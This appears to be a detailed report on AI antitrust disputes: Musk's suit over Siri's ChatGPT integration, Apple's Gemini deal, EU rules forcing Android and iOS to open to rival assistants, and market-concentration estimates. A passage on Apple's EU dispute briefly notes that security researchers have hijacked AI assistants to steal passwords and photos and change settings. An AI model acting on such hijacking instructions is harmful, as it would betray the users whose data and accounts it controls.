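At the end of September 2025, Apple and OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. Apple's lawyers wrote that the companies' agreement was "expressly not exclusive" and that everyone knew Apple meant to work with other chatbots, according to the filing quoted in Dawn's *Apple, OpenAI ask US judge to dismiss Musk’s suit over AI competition* (2025). Apple also told the court that "choosing one partner first is not unlawful", that people could use other chatbots through apps and browsers, and that X and Grok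 ranked high in the App Store's charts.

If the contract contains the words Apple quoted, Musk's companies have to show that it was exclusive in practice. They can point out that Apple released the ChatGPT feature in December 2024, and that 21 months later ChatGPT was still the only outside chatbot with a documented place in Siri. The longer Apple goes without adding a second chatbot, the less convincing it is to describe ChatGPT as the "first". But Apple was late with most of its AI plans in that period and couldn't finish its own assistant, so it may not have got round to adding Grok.

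Payments between the companies would be better evidence, as they were in the search case. Bloomberg reported in June 2024 that Apple and OpenAI were not expected to pay each other at first, and that OpenAI would benefit from reaching Apple's users. If so, Apple had little to lose by adding Grok, and Musk's companies need another explanation for why the agreement would have kept Apple from adding it.

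### How the Gemini deal affects the suit

Apple's deal with Google badly damages the lawsuit's theory in one respect. Apple announced its partnership with OpenAI in June 2024 and the Gemini deal in January 2026. Apple could hardly have given the more important job to OpenAI's strongest competitor if OpenAI had locked it up. The deal also makes it harder to blame the ChatGPT agreement for Grok's absence. If Apple was free to choose Google, it may have passed over xAI because it preferred Google's models, price or reputation.

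The deal also helps Musk's companies in some ways. Google supplies technology for Siri's own models, while ChatGPT is a separate chatbot that Siri can call on. Apple could have promised OpenAI the chatbot role and still been free to choose another company to supply the models. The deal also came after the suit began, so it is weak evidence of what Apple had agreed to earlier. And if Apple could rebuild Siri around a new supplier's technology, it would struggle to argue that adding one more chatbot was technically too difficult.

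The suit and the January post fit together awkwardly. The suit presents OpenAI as the monopolist in chatbots, and in that market a stronger Google would reduce concentration. Take the complaint's 80% for ChatGPT and the 7% that OpenAI estimated for Gemini in December 2024. Those two companies contribute this much to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index:

$$80^2 + 7^2 = 6{,}449$$

If the new Siri took 10 points of use from ChatGPT, and all of it counted as Google's, their contribution would fall:

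$$70^2 + 17^2 = 5{,}189$$

Musk can resolve the contradiction by saying that he meant Google's whole business, including Android and Chrome, and not just chatbots. His post supports that reading. But then he cannot use the suit's market definition to show that the Gemini deal concentrates power.

### From the first ruling to the settlement

Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the case on 13 November 2025. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they could amount to a violation. Pittman gave no explanation, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025). Scarcella reported that Pittman warned against reading the decision as a judgment on the merits and left factual disputes for later.

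Musk's companies then requested OpenAI's source code to prove that Apple could have integrated Grok or several chatbots at once. They declined OpenAI's offer to drop any argument about technical infeasibility that relied on the code. Magistrate Judge Hal Ray of the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas rejected the request in an *Order* (2026) of 22 January. He found the code irrelevant to whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok, and added that it "certainly would be of great interest" to a competitor.

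In February, OpenAI accused xAI of destroying evidence. It submitted a sworn statement by xAI's former finance chief, who now works for OpenAI. He said that Musk had communicated with him about business only through apps that deleted messages, and that Musk's messages were set to disappear within a week. OpenAI also complained that xAI had produced no internal documents on the substance of its claims, including the barriers it said it faced. If OpenAI's allegations are accurate, the jury will have fewer internal xAI records to check Musk's account against.

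A ruling in May brought the Gemini deal into the case. *Court grants Musk's bid to add Craig Federighi to Apple/OpenAI lawsuit* reports that Ray ordered Apple to hand over relevant documents held by Federighi, its software chief, by 17 June. He also granted part of xAI's request for documents on Apple's partnership with Google. He thought the full request went beyond what was relevant to OpenAI's defense, which implies that some of the material was relevant. He refused a request about iPhone sales because general competition among smartphones was far outside the claims. This refusal is a bad sign for the part of the theory in which Apple protects an iPhone monopoly.

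In June, Pittman upheld an order to search Musk's email accounts at Tesla and SpaceX. 9to5Mac reported that xAI's finance chief had written to Musk about xAI business at his SpaceX address. Musk evidently did not keep his companies' affairs separate, which makes it harder to treat his remarks on Google as independent of xAI's interests.

Apple sued OpenAI, its alleged co-conspirator, over trade secrets in July, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. By then, a judge had twice dismissed xAI's trade-secrets case against OpenAI. Apple's suit makes a continuing alliance between Apple and OpenAI less plausible, but it doesn't rule out an earlier illegal agreement.

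On 14 September 2026, the day Apple released the new Siri to the public, X and SpaceXAI dropped their claims against Apple. Katz (2026), in *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*, reported that they did so with prejudice, which means they cannot bring the same claims again. The filing gave no reasons, according to Claims Journal's *Musk’s X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026).

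OpenAI filed an emergency motion the next day to see the agreement, arguing that the terms might undermine the claims it still faced, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. If Apple had promised Grok a place in Siri, for example, OpenAI could argue that its own agreement had never prevented that. Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms* reported that Pittman first ordered the companies to show him the settlement privately. He then refused to let OpenAI see it because he found it irrelevant to the case against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*.

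The settlement does not establish whether the claims had merit. Apple may have settled because it feared losing, because a trial would have cost more, or because it wanted to keep its contracts and executives' emails out of open court. Musk's companies may have won something valuable or given up a weak claim. Outsiders cannot tell whether Musk can still sue Apple over Gemini, because the claims he dropped concerned ChatGPT but settlements often also cover related disputes.

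### The trial against OpenAI

A jury in Fort Worth will hear the remaining claims in March 2027, according to the Chinese business news site 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026). OpenAI's lead lawyer will be Gary Bornstein, who also represents the game maker Epic Games in its long fight with Apple over the App Store.

Apple's absence does not end the conspiracy claim, because a plaintiff may sue just one party to an illegal agreement. In antitrust cases each conspirator is liable for the whole harm, and under *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) it cannot make the others pay a share. Courts generally triple the damages first and then subtract what other defendants have paid to settle. If the jury found harm of $D$ and Apple had paid $S$, OpenAI would owe

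$$3D - S$$

If the harm were $1 billion and the settlement $200 million, tripling the harm and then subtracting the settlement would leave $2.8 billion in damages. The settlement's terms could therefore matter a good deal after a verdict, even though Pittman found them irrelevant to the claims.

A win for Musk's companies would support the idea that an AI company can gain unlawful power from being built into Siri. It would not show that Google has done so, because the jury will be judging a different contract, under which users see the supplier's name and choose to send it their questions. A loss might not settle how much power an AI company gains from Siri, because the jury could decide only that the agreement was not exclusive or that Grok's troubles had other causes.

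### What self-interest does to the argument

Because Musk has a stake in the matter, claims that people have to take on his word deserve less weight. These include xAI's account of how Apple turned it down and its claims about what Grok lost. They also include his opinion that Google's power is "unreasonable", to the extent that people accept it because of his industry expertise.

One way to measure the effect is to ask how likely he was to object in either case. By Bayes' rule, his objection should change the odds that the deal is harmful by the factor

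$$\frac{P(\text{objects} \mid \text{harmful})}{P(\text{objects} \mid \text{harmless})}$$

Suppose there was a 95% chance that Musk would object to a harmful deal and a 90% chance that he would object to a harmless one. His objection would then be about 1.06 times as likely if the deal was harmful, which would move someone who thought harm as likely as not from 50% to about 51%. These numbers are invented, but 90% is reasonable for a harmless deal. Musk had attacked Apple's previous partnership with an AI competitor on the day it was announced, and a deal that merely improved Siri would also have hurt Grok. His long distrust of Google makes him more likely to be sincere, but it adds little evidence that the deal is harmful, because someone who has distrusted Google since 2015 would object whether or not it was.

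Musk's stake does not affect whether his argument is valid. Google does own Android and Chrome. Whether supplying Siri's model adds to the power they give it depends on the contract, Apple's freedom to leave and what users do, not on who makes the criticism. The charge of hypocrisy does not invalidate the argument either. If it is dangerous for one company to control both a leading model and the products through which people use it, that is a reason to watch X and Grok as well as Google.

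Competitors are often the first to notice when a contract shuts them out, and antitrust authorities routinely listen to them. Netscape, whose browser Microsoft was trying to crush, helped bring about the Microsoft case. But the government won that case with Microsoft's contracts and internal emails, not Netscape's opinion. The nearest equivalent for the Gemini deal is the Apple–Google documents that Ray ordered Apple to produce, some of which may become public at the March trial.

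## How regulators treat Apple's and Google's control of phone assistants

In their suit over Siri, Musk's companies had to define a market and allege that a contract harmed competition in it. They must prove that harm before a court can order a remedy. The EU, the UK and Japan have passed laws that regulate the largest platforms without requiring most of these steps. The European Commission, the EU's executive, is already using the EU law to decide what Apple and Google must let rival assistants do on a phone.

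### Designation instead of proof

Lawyers call these rules *ex ante* because they apply before anyone has shown harm. The EU's version is the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which took effect in 2023. The Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper for a particular service, usually because the company is very large and the service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. After an investigation, it can also designate a company for a service below those thresholds, as it did with the iPad's operating system. Once designated, a company has six months to comply with a fixed list of duties.

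The Commission doesn't have to show that a particular breach hurt competition. In a March 2025 decision on Apple, it wrote that the legislator had "explicitly rejected" case-by-case inquiries into competitive effects, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the EU's rules for assistants.

Regulating through the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) can be years faster than bringing ordinary competition cases. The US government sued Google over search in 2020, won a final judgment in December 2025 and is still arguing the appeal. The European Commission designated Google's main services under the DMA in September 2023, and Google had to comply by March 2024. In its first report on how the DMA is working, *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), the Commission argues that achieving the same results through ordinary competition cases would have cost more and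 taken much longer.

The Commission was assessing its own law, and it has moved more slowly on assistants than that comparison suggests. Google has had a duty to open Android to rivals since March 2024, but the Commission didn't specify what this meant for AI until July 2026, and Google has until August 2027 to make most of the required changes. Setting rules in advance removes the need to argue about harm, but regulators and companies still have to argue about engineering.

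### How the DMA covers assistants

Virtual assistants are one of the ten kinds of service that the Commission can regulate under the DMA. As of 14 September 2026, the Commission had never designated one, according to *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* (Constantin, 2026). In April, its list of designated services had 23 entries from seven companies. The list includes Android and Chrome, the two Google products that Musk named, and Apple's iOS, iPadOS, Safari and App Store.

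The Commission can still regulate assistants through the operating systems they run on. Article 6(7) of the DMA requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free access to the operating system features that its own services use. If Siri can read an iPhone's screen, Apple has to make that ability available to ChatGPT or Grok, even though Siri is not a designated service.

Designating Siri would add other duties for Apple, mainly to show a choice screen asking people which assistant they want when they first use Siri. In March, European broadcasters asked the Commission to designate assistants including Siri. Judging by the experiment on Bing and Google, a choice screen alone might not change much.

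The April review left the DMA unchanged. Many respondents to the Commission's consultation wanted the law to cover AI fully, but the Commission concluded that two years of experience was too little to justify an amendment. The European Commission explains in *DMA Review*, a set of answers about the review, that an AI service may be part of a service it has already designated or a separate one that could qualify as a virtual assistant. It promised to assess whether some AI services belong in the second group.

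ICLE, the research center that supports Google in the search appeal, points out that this leaves a gap, because the Commission cannot designate an AI company, however large, unless its product fits one of the listed categories. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, called the review a missed opportunity on AI and cloud computing. The gap matters most for chatbots with a huge audience of their own, such as ChatGPT, and less for Musk's complaint, which was about a company that already owns an operating system and a browser.

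### What Google has to open on Android

On 16 July 2026 the Commission adopted a binding decision on how Google must give rival assistants access to Android. About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android phone, and the Commission found that Gemini had almost exclusive use of several features that make an assistant useful. The decision covers 11 features, which the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sorts into four groups:

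| Kind of access | What a rival assistant will be able to do |
|---|---|
| Opening the assistant | Start when the user holds the home button or speaks a wake word |
| Context | Use data that apps store on the phone, what is on the screen, and input from the microphone, camera and other sensors |
| Actions | Carry out tasks in other apps and change the phone's settings |
| Resources | Use the AI models already on the phone, run its own models there, and keep working in the background |

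A wake word is a phrase, such as "Hey Google", that wakes a phone's assistant. The phone has to listen for it all the time, even with the screen off, so it uses a special chip to check sounds against a small stored model of the phrase. An ordinary app can't listen this way, so the owner has to find and open it, which is awkward when driving or cooking. Google will have to let rivals store their own sound models.

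An assistant needs context to understand a request like "tell her when I land". It has to know whose message is on the screen and find the flight in the user's email. Android has a central store of this kind of information that Google's services can search. Under the decision, rivals can search it too, but only for data that both the user and the app allow other assistants to access.

An assistant can act in another app in two ways. The app's developer can publish a list of actions, such as "send a message" or "create a note", which the assistant calls directly. If the app has no such list, the assistant can operate it as a person would, by reading the screen and tapping buttons in a hidden window. The Commission gives the example of an assistant that opens a shopping list, reads it, and orders each item in a supermarket's app while the owner does something else. The second method works with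 many more apps but is more dangerous, because the assistant can press any button in the app and may press the wrong one by mistake.

The decision gives rivals the same abilities as Gemini, and Google can't charge for them or reserve them for the phone's default assistant. But phone makers may still choose which apps to preinstall and sell those placements, so Google can pay Samsung to make Gemini the assistant people find on a new phone. Even if Grok were better, xAI would still have to persuade people to change the default.

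Google has until the release of Android 18, or 1 August 2027 at the latest, to deliver most features. It has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. According to the European Commission's press release *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), users will see the first changes from July 2027. This kind of decision carries no fine. If Google ignored it, the Commission would have to open a separate non-compliance case.

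### Google's part in approving its rivals

*Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, called the Commission's April draft "substantive and well-targeted". The final decision is softer because it lets Google require certification before a rival can use five of the features, including screen automation, app data and actions in other apps. Independent bodies will do some of the certifying, but Wolters Kluwer notes that Google approves those bodies, can revoke a certificate, and appoints whoever hears appeals.

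Some of the conditions are vague. An assistant must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" and be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" (the risks of software that acts by itself). Google can also suspend an assistant based on consistent evidence of practices that could cause users immediate harm, but the decision doesn't specify how strong that evidence must be. The five restricted features are roughly the ones a rival needs most, so a slow or hostile certification process could undo much of the decision's benefit.

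The Commission has limited this risk by requiring Google to publish draft terms for rivals to comment on by 1 February 2027 and to accept applications from May. Each assessment may take no more than four weeks, and Google may not add commercial conditions. Some vetting is sensible for software that can read a person's messages and spend their money. But outsiders will find it hard to see how well the process works, because the final decision cut back the progress reports that the draft decision would have made public.

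A second decision that day requires Google to share anonymized search data with competitors, including eligible chatbots that search the web, from January 2027 at a price set by a formula. Musk's company might therefore get search data for Grok in Europe while American courts are still considering a similar duty in the search judgment.

### Why iPhones in the EU do not have Siri AI

Apple has the same duty as Google under Article 6(7), and responded by keeping its new assistant off European phones. It explained why on 8 June in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026).

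Apple warns about what a malicious or hijacked assistant could do. It says that under the Commission's "extreme interpretation" of the DMA, it would have to give any other assistant the same access to messages and apps as Siri AI on the day Siri AI launched. Another company's assistant could then read and send messages, buy things, open files and operate any app without the owner watching each step. Apple notes that security researchers have already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos and to change account settings. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* reports that Greg Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, told the French site Numerama that a third party could delete users' photos without their knowledge.

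Apple proposed giving rival assistants the same features as Siri AI through software it called a Trusted System Agent, which would sit between the assistant and the phone. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU first, then introduce the agent gradually over 18 months. Apple says the Commission rejected this plan and every other one it offered.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied the next day that withholding Siri AI was Apple's decision alone and that "absolutely nothing in the DMA" stops Apple from introducing new products, ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reported. He said Apple had failed to develop a way of opening the iPhone that met the EU's privacy and security standards, and had asked for an exemption instead.

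Regnier said an 18-month exemption was "not an option", because during that time other assistants would not have had the same chance with iPhone users as Siri AI, which he noted was "powered by Google". He compared the Commission to a police officer who can't exempt a driver from the speed limit. In the Android decision, the Commission answered the privacy argument by saying that users should decide which assistants to trust and what each may access. EU data protection and cybersecurity law would continue to apply to every assistant.

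Apple is right that opening the two operating systems to outside services could put security and privacy at risk. Experts interviewed for BNN Bloomberg's *Google and Apple are clashing with the EU* (2026) agreed, although some doubted that privacy was Google's main reason for objecting. Apple's motives are mixed too. Battelle (2026), in *Who Should Govern Us, Apple or…The Government?*, argued that the DMA opens the door to competition, "which Apple would prefer to avoid".

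Apple's decision to launch Siri AI on Macs in the EU weakens its case. Pixel Envy pointed out that the Mac is relatively unrestricted and already runs outside software. The legal difference is clearer than the technical one, because the Commission has designated the iPhone and iPad operating systems but not the Mac's. Apple withheld Siri AI from the devices where it would have to share Siri's abilities, and from the Apple Watch, which needs a paired iPhone to run it.

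The Commission's position also has a weakness. Five weeks after refusing to give Apple 18 months, it gave Google more than 12 months to open most of the Android features and more than 24 for simultaneous wake words, so Gemini can keep its advantages on European phones in the meantime. The Commission also let Google vet its rivals, although it had told Apple in its 2025 decision that a gatekeeper could not choose who benefits from access. The situations differ because Google's features were already on the market, while Apple could still build in access before launch. But Apple could fairly ask for a certification scheme like Google's, which might be the basis for a compromise.

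If iPhone owners spent those 18 months with an assistant that could read their messages while its rivals could not, many might never try another. The search experiment suggests something similar happened with Bing.

Tim Cook and Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, discussed the dispute by video on 30 June. Both sides called the talk constructive, but neither described any agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). An EU official contrasted Apple with Google, whose changes to Android had led to a formal consultation on how it could comply and avoid fines (MacRumors, 2026). At the start of November, Siri AI was still missing from European iPhones. mobiFlip reported that Apple had begun to speak of constructive cooperation, and guessed that the assistant would arrive in spring 2027 (*Apple und Siri AI in der EU*, 2026).

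For now, the dispute limits what Google gets from the Gemini deal, because Siri AI can't bring Google's technology to iPhone owners in the EU. The effect is small worldwide. The research firm Omdia counts about 427 million iPhones and Android phones under EU rules, less than 9% of the roughly 5 billion in use.

### The United Kingdom and Japan

The UK and Japan have also passed laws against unfair practices by digital platforms. Under both laws, the regulator first designates the companies covered, but the amount of work it must do afterwards differs.

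In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can find that a company has "strategic market status" in a digital activity, which means substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic importance. The finding lasts five years but creates few duties by itself. To impose more, the CMA has to write conduct requirements for the company and consult on each one. This makes the British system slower to start than the DMA, but easier to fit to a particular problem.

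In October 2025, the CMA designated Apple and Google for their mobile platforms, which include operating systems, app stores and browsers. In February 2026, the CMA proposed to accept commitments from both companies instead of imposing its first requirements on app stores. Under these commitments, both companies would review and rank apps fairly, and Apple would consider developers' requests for access to iOS features. An AI company could make such a request, but a promise to consider it fairly is much weaker than the EU's requirement to provide equal access.

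The CMA had also designated Google for general search earlier that October. That designation covered the AI answers in Google's search results but not the Gemini assistant, which the CMA said it would keep under review. British law can therefore apply to assistants through the operating system, as the DMA does, but the October designations did not make assistants a regulated activity of their own.

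Japan's smartphone act has applied in full since 18 December 2025. It covers operating systems, app stores, browsers and search engines, and Japan's Fair Trade Commission has designated Apple and Google under it. The companies must allow rival app stores and payment systems, show choice screens for browsers and search engines, and let other developers use operating system features as effectively as their own apps do. They may restrict access to protect security, privacy or children if no milder measure would work.

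Assistants are not one of the four kinds of software in the Japanese act, but the duty to share operating system features applies to them. As a result, Apple let iPhone owners in Japan assign the side button to another company's voice assistant with iOS 26.2 in December 2025. An assistant opened with that button doesn't automatically get Siri's access to messages and apps, so Siri keeps its more valuable advantages. In June 2026, Apple said it would hold back Siri AI in the EU and China, but did not name Japan. Japan's broader exceptions for security and privacy may be part of the reason.

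### The US case against Apple

The United States has no comparable law, so the government has to sue. In March 2024 the Justice Department and a group of states accused Apple of illegally maintaining a monopoly in smartphones. They say Apple did this by restricting products that would make it easier to leave the iPhone, such as super apps, cloud gaming, messaging, smartwatches and digital wallets. A federal judge in New Jersey refused to dismiss the case in June 2025. The case has not yet gone to trial, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

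Assistants are not among the five examples, and the government filed its complaint three months before Apple announced Apple Intelligence. The case could still affect them. If the government proves that Apple kept its monopoly by denying rivals access to iPhone features, a court could order Apple to open those features and include assistants in the order, much as Judge Mehta extended the search judgment to AI. That would take years, and Apple would presumably appeal.

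An order about access is more likely than a breakup. According to Law360, US agencies have tried three times to break up large technology companies and failed each time. An access order would give American iPhone owners roughly what the DMA promises Europeans, but the government would first have to prove harm.

### Who supplies the model

The European, British and Japanese rules govern who may reach a phone's owner and on what terms, but not which company supplies the model behind the phone maker's own assistant. If Apple complied fully with the DMA, an iPhone owner in Paris could open Grok with a wake word, let it read the screen and have it book a taxi, but Siri would still run on models built with Gemini's help. Apple's duties would be the same if it replaced Google with Anthropic.

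The Android decision comes closest to regulating models. Google must let rival assistants use the AI models already on the phone, including its small model Gemini Nano, as effectively as its own services do. It must also let them run their own models on the phone. This prevents Google from using its control of the phone to hold back another company's model, but it doesn't affect what Google sells to Apple. It might spread Google's technology further, since some rivals may use Gemini Nano instead of building their own small models.

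The DMA covers ten types of service, including cloud computing but not the sale of a model to another company. Google's data centers run the largest of Siri's models, but the Commission is investigating only Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services for possible designation. In the US, the search judgment limits some of Google's AI contracts, though it may not cover a model that Apple pays for.

That leaves ordinary competition law, which can apply to a supply contract that shuts out rivals, but only with proof of harm. According to its April review, the Commission has used this law to investigate Google's use of online content for AI and Meta's exclusion of other companies' assistants from WhatsApp. Neither those investigations nor the two DMA decisions of July concern the Gemini deal. Regnier brought up Google's role in Siri only as a reason to open the iPhone to other assistants, and he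 announced no inquiry into the contract. Authorities can examine an agreement for months before announcing a case, so the lack of an announcement doesn't rule one out.

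## How concentrated the distribution of AI is

Under ordinary competition law, proving harm starts with defining a market. Musk named only two products, Android and Chrome, and both have very large market shares worldwide. Whether the Gemini deal makes the distribution of AI more concentrated depends heavily on what the market shares measure.

### Android, Chrome and the iPhone

The web analytics company Statcounter measures each phone operating system's share of website visits, which roughly tracks phones in use. MobiLoud's *Android vs iOS Market Share* (2026) compiles Statcounter's figures for January to September. Counterpoint Research (2026) counts phones sold, which fluctuate with Apple's autumn launches. For browsers, TechnologyChecker's *Chrome Market Share Q3 2026* (2026) uses data from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites and can distinguish people from bots.

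| What the figure counts | Google | Apple | Source and period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web traffic from phones, worldwide | Android 68.5% | iOS 31.3% | MobiLoud, January–September 2026 |
| Web traffic from phones, US | Android 40.1% | iOS 59.8% | MobiLoud, January–September 2026 |
| Phones sold, worldwide | Android 74% | iOS 21% | Counterpoint Research, July–September 2026 |
| Phones sold, US | Android 46% | iOS 54% | Counterpoint Research, July–September 2026 |
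| Web traffic from all devices, worldwide | Chrome 68.6% | Safari 17.8% | TechnologyChecker, July–September 2026 |

Apple says it has more than 2.5 billion active devices, but that includes iPads, Macs and everything else it makes. Google's latest figure for Android, from May 2025, is more than 3 billion. Counterpoint estimates that about one in four smartphones in use is an iPhone.

The shares for Android and Chrome overlap, because someone who browses with Chrome on an Android phone counts in both. Android's share also overstates Google's control. Many phones in China run Android without Google's apps, and unlike Apple, which makes every iPhone, Google makes few Android phones itself. Google's Pixel phones account for 3.7% of American phone traffic and Samsung's phones for 22.1%, so Samsung has a say in which assistant its customers see first.

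The iPhone is worth more to an AI company than its share of phones suggests. According to MobiLoud, people spent $117 billion in Apple's App Store in 2025 and $49 billion in Google's, and 73% of spending on app subscriptions came through iOS. Subscriptions are a major source of income for chatbot companies. iPhone owners also rarely switch to another kind of phone. In the first quarter of 2026, 87% of Americans who bought an iPhone were replacing an older one. A chatbot company that can't reach them on an iPhone probably won't reach them on another phone later.

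Musk was therefore right that Google already controls important routes to users. In the United States, though, Apple has the larger share of phones, and the Gemini deal left Apple in control of its phones.

### Who uses which chatbot

Chatbot figures vary more than phone figures because people use chatbots on websites, in apps and inside other products. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) uses estimates from the analytics company Similarweb. The shares below are based on October 2026 visits to the websites of seven chatbots, including Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and DeepSeek.

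| Chatbot | Share of US visits | Share of visits worldwide | Users the company reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62.9% | 56.6% | 1.2 billion a week (September) |
| Gemini | 16.5% | 24.7% | 950 million a month, in the Gemini app (July) |
| Claude | 14.8% | 11.7% | No current figure |
| Grok | 2.6% | 1.9% | Not given |
| The other three together | 3.2% | 5.0% | Not given |

Web-visit figures omit Meta AI because most people use it inside Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. They also understate the use of Gemini, which many people access through Android, the Google app or Google's office software.

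Other methods give quite different shares. Fortune (2026) reported in February that, according to the research company Apptopia, ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market had fallen from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3%, while Gemini's had risen from 14.7% to 25.2%. Statcounter (2026), which counts clicks from chatbots to other websites, put ChatGPT at 78.16% in March and Gemini at 8.65%. A chatbot that rarely links to other sites will have a low share by this method even if many people use it.

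None of these figures includes Siri, so a question that Apple's models answer through Siri doesn't count toward Gemini's share or any other chatbot's. The chatbot data can show how strong Google's rivals are, but they can't directly measure what Google gained from the deal.

### How the index changes with the market

For US phone operating systems, using the traffic shares above and counting everything else as one company, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up squared percentage shares, is

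$$59.8^2 + 40.1^2 + 0.1^2 \approx 5{,}184$$

Now suppose the market is the supply of models for the assistants built into American phones. Before the deal, assume that Apple supplied the model on every iPhone and Google the one on every Android phone. This ignores ChatGPT's optional place in Siri and the assistants that some Android makers build themselves. On these assumptions, the index is again about 5,184. After the deal, if every iPhone counts as Google's, it becomes

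$$(59.8 + 40.1)^2 + 0.1^2 \approx 9{,}980$$

If Apple and Google had merged their assistant businesses, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of market concentration would have risen by 4,796 points, twice the product of their percentage shares, to nearly its maximum of 10,000. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, the US antitrust agencies presume a merger illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. The rise would have been almost 48 times the 100-point threshold.

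But those thresholds do not govern a supply contract. A merger usually ends competition between two companies permanently, whereas Apple still competes with Google in phones and assistants. The agencies also currently have no general guidelines for collaborations between competitors. They withdrew the previous guidelines, from 2000, at the end of the last administration. In February 2026 they asked for views on a replacement, including on joint licensing and conditional dealing, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

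The figure of 9,980 also assumes that all iPhones run the new Siri, which older ones cannot. Let $f$ be the fraction of iPhone traffic that comes from phones running models built with Gemini's help, and credit the rest to Apple. Leaving out the last 0.1%, the index is

$$HHI = (40.1 + 59.8f)^2 + (59.8 - 59.8f)^2$$

If $f$ is 40%, an invented but plausible value, the index is about 5,386, only 202 points higher than before the deal. If $f$ is about a third, Google and Apple swap shares and the index doesn't change. If $f$ is below a third, the index is lower than before the deal, because Google is taking share from a larger supplier. As people replace their old iPhones, the index will approach 9,980, even without another contract between Apple and Google.

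Apple trains its own models with help from Gemini, and a regulator could reasonably count them as Apple's. In that case, the deal would not change the index.

| Market in the United States | Assumption | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Phone operating systems | Shares of phone web traffic | 5,184 |
| Models for built-in assistants, before the deal | Apple supplies iPhones, Google supplies Android phones | 5,184 |
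| Models for built-in assistants, after the deal | Google gets credit for 40% of iPhones | 5,386 |
| Models for built-in assistants, after the deal | Google gets credit for every iPhone | 9,980 |
| Models for built-in assistants, after the deal | Apple gets credit for its own models | 5,184 |
| Chatbots | Shares of web visits to seven chatbots | 4,458 |

Chatbots are also a highly concentrated market, mainly because of ChatGPT. The worldwide index, calculated from Momentic's figures, fell from 5,577 in October 2025 to 3,968 in October 2026, partly because Gemini took share from the much larger ChatGPT. The index's level is less certain than its decline. Statcounter's click figures for March give 6,252, while Apptopia's app figures give at least 2,687, counting only ChatGPT and Gemini. All of these are above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

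Which of these markets matters depends on who might be harmed. For someone choosing a chatbot, the last row matters most, and the Gemini deal doesn't directly affect it. For a company that sells models, the built-in assistants look more relevant, but the jump to 9,980 is misleading. Before the deal, Apple made the main model behind Siri itself, so OpenAI and Anthropic had no share to lose. They lost out on a contract that Apple had only recently decided to offer to outsiders.

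The high figure is more useful as a measure of shared dependence. If a flaw in Gemini spread to Apple's models, it could affect the built-in assistants on both iPhones and Android phones, no matter how many companies had bid for Apple's contract. PPC Land pointed out that app developers who use Apple Intelligence also rely indirectly on Google's technology.

### Chips, clouds and models

A broader worry is that a few companies own most of what an AI product needs, from the chips to the devices people use it on. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, examined part of this concern when it studied three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The FTC put the total investment at more than $20 billion.

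The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes four layers of the industry: chips, cloud computing, data and models, and applications. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each design AI chips, rent out computing power and develop their own models. Google also owns Android and Chrome, so it has a large business in every layer.

FTC staff used internal company documents to describe how the partnerships worked:

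- The cloud companies received shares in the AI developers and rights to some of their revenue, and in some cases a say in their decisions or exclusive terms.
- The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investor's own cloud services.
- The cloud companies learned about their partners' finances, customers and technical methods. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output.
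- Changing cloud companies could be slow and expensive. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later.

Deals between AI companies can transfer people as well as technology. One of the FTC's examples is Google's 2024 deal with the chatbot startup Character.AI, which brought the startup's chief executive to Google. He became one of the three people leading work on Gemini.

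The staff identified three risks to watch. The partnerships might limit other developers' access to computing power and skilled people, make it harder for AI companies to change suppliers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors lack. The staff did not conclude that any of this had harmed competition. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, still objected to that chapter as speculation and advised readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He voted to publish the rest, and agreed that the FTC should stop large technology companies from controlling AI developers to weaken a competitive threat.

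His criticism is fair when applied to the predictions, since the study covered five companies and took about a year. The contract terms are stronger evidence because they come from the companies' documents. The UK's competition authority investigated the Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic partnerships as possible mergers and closed both cases.

Apple is in a different position from the AI developers in the study. It doesn't need Google's money, neither company has announced that Google will take a stake in Apple, and Apple can afford to end the deal. Two of the FTC's concerns still apply to some extent: the cost of changing suppliers and what a partner can learn from working together.

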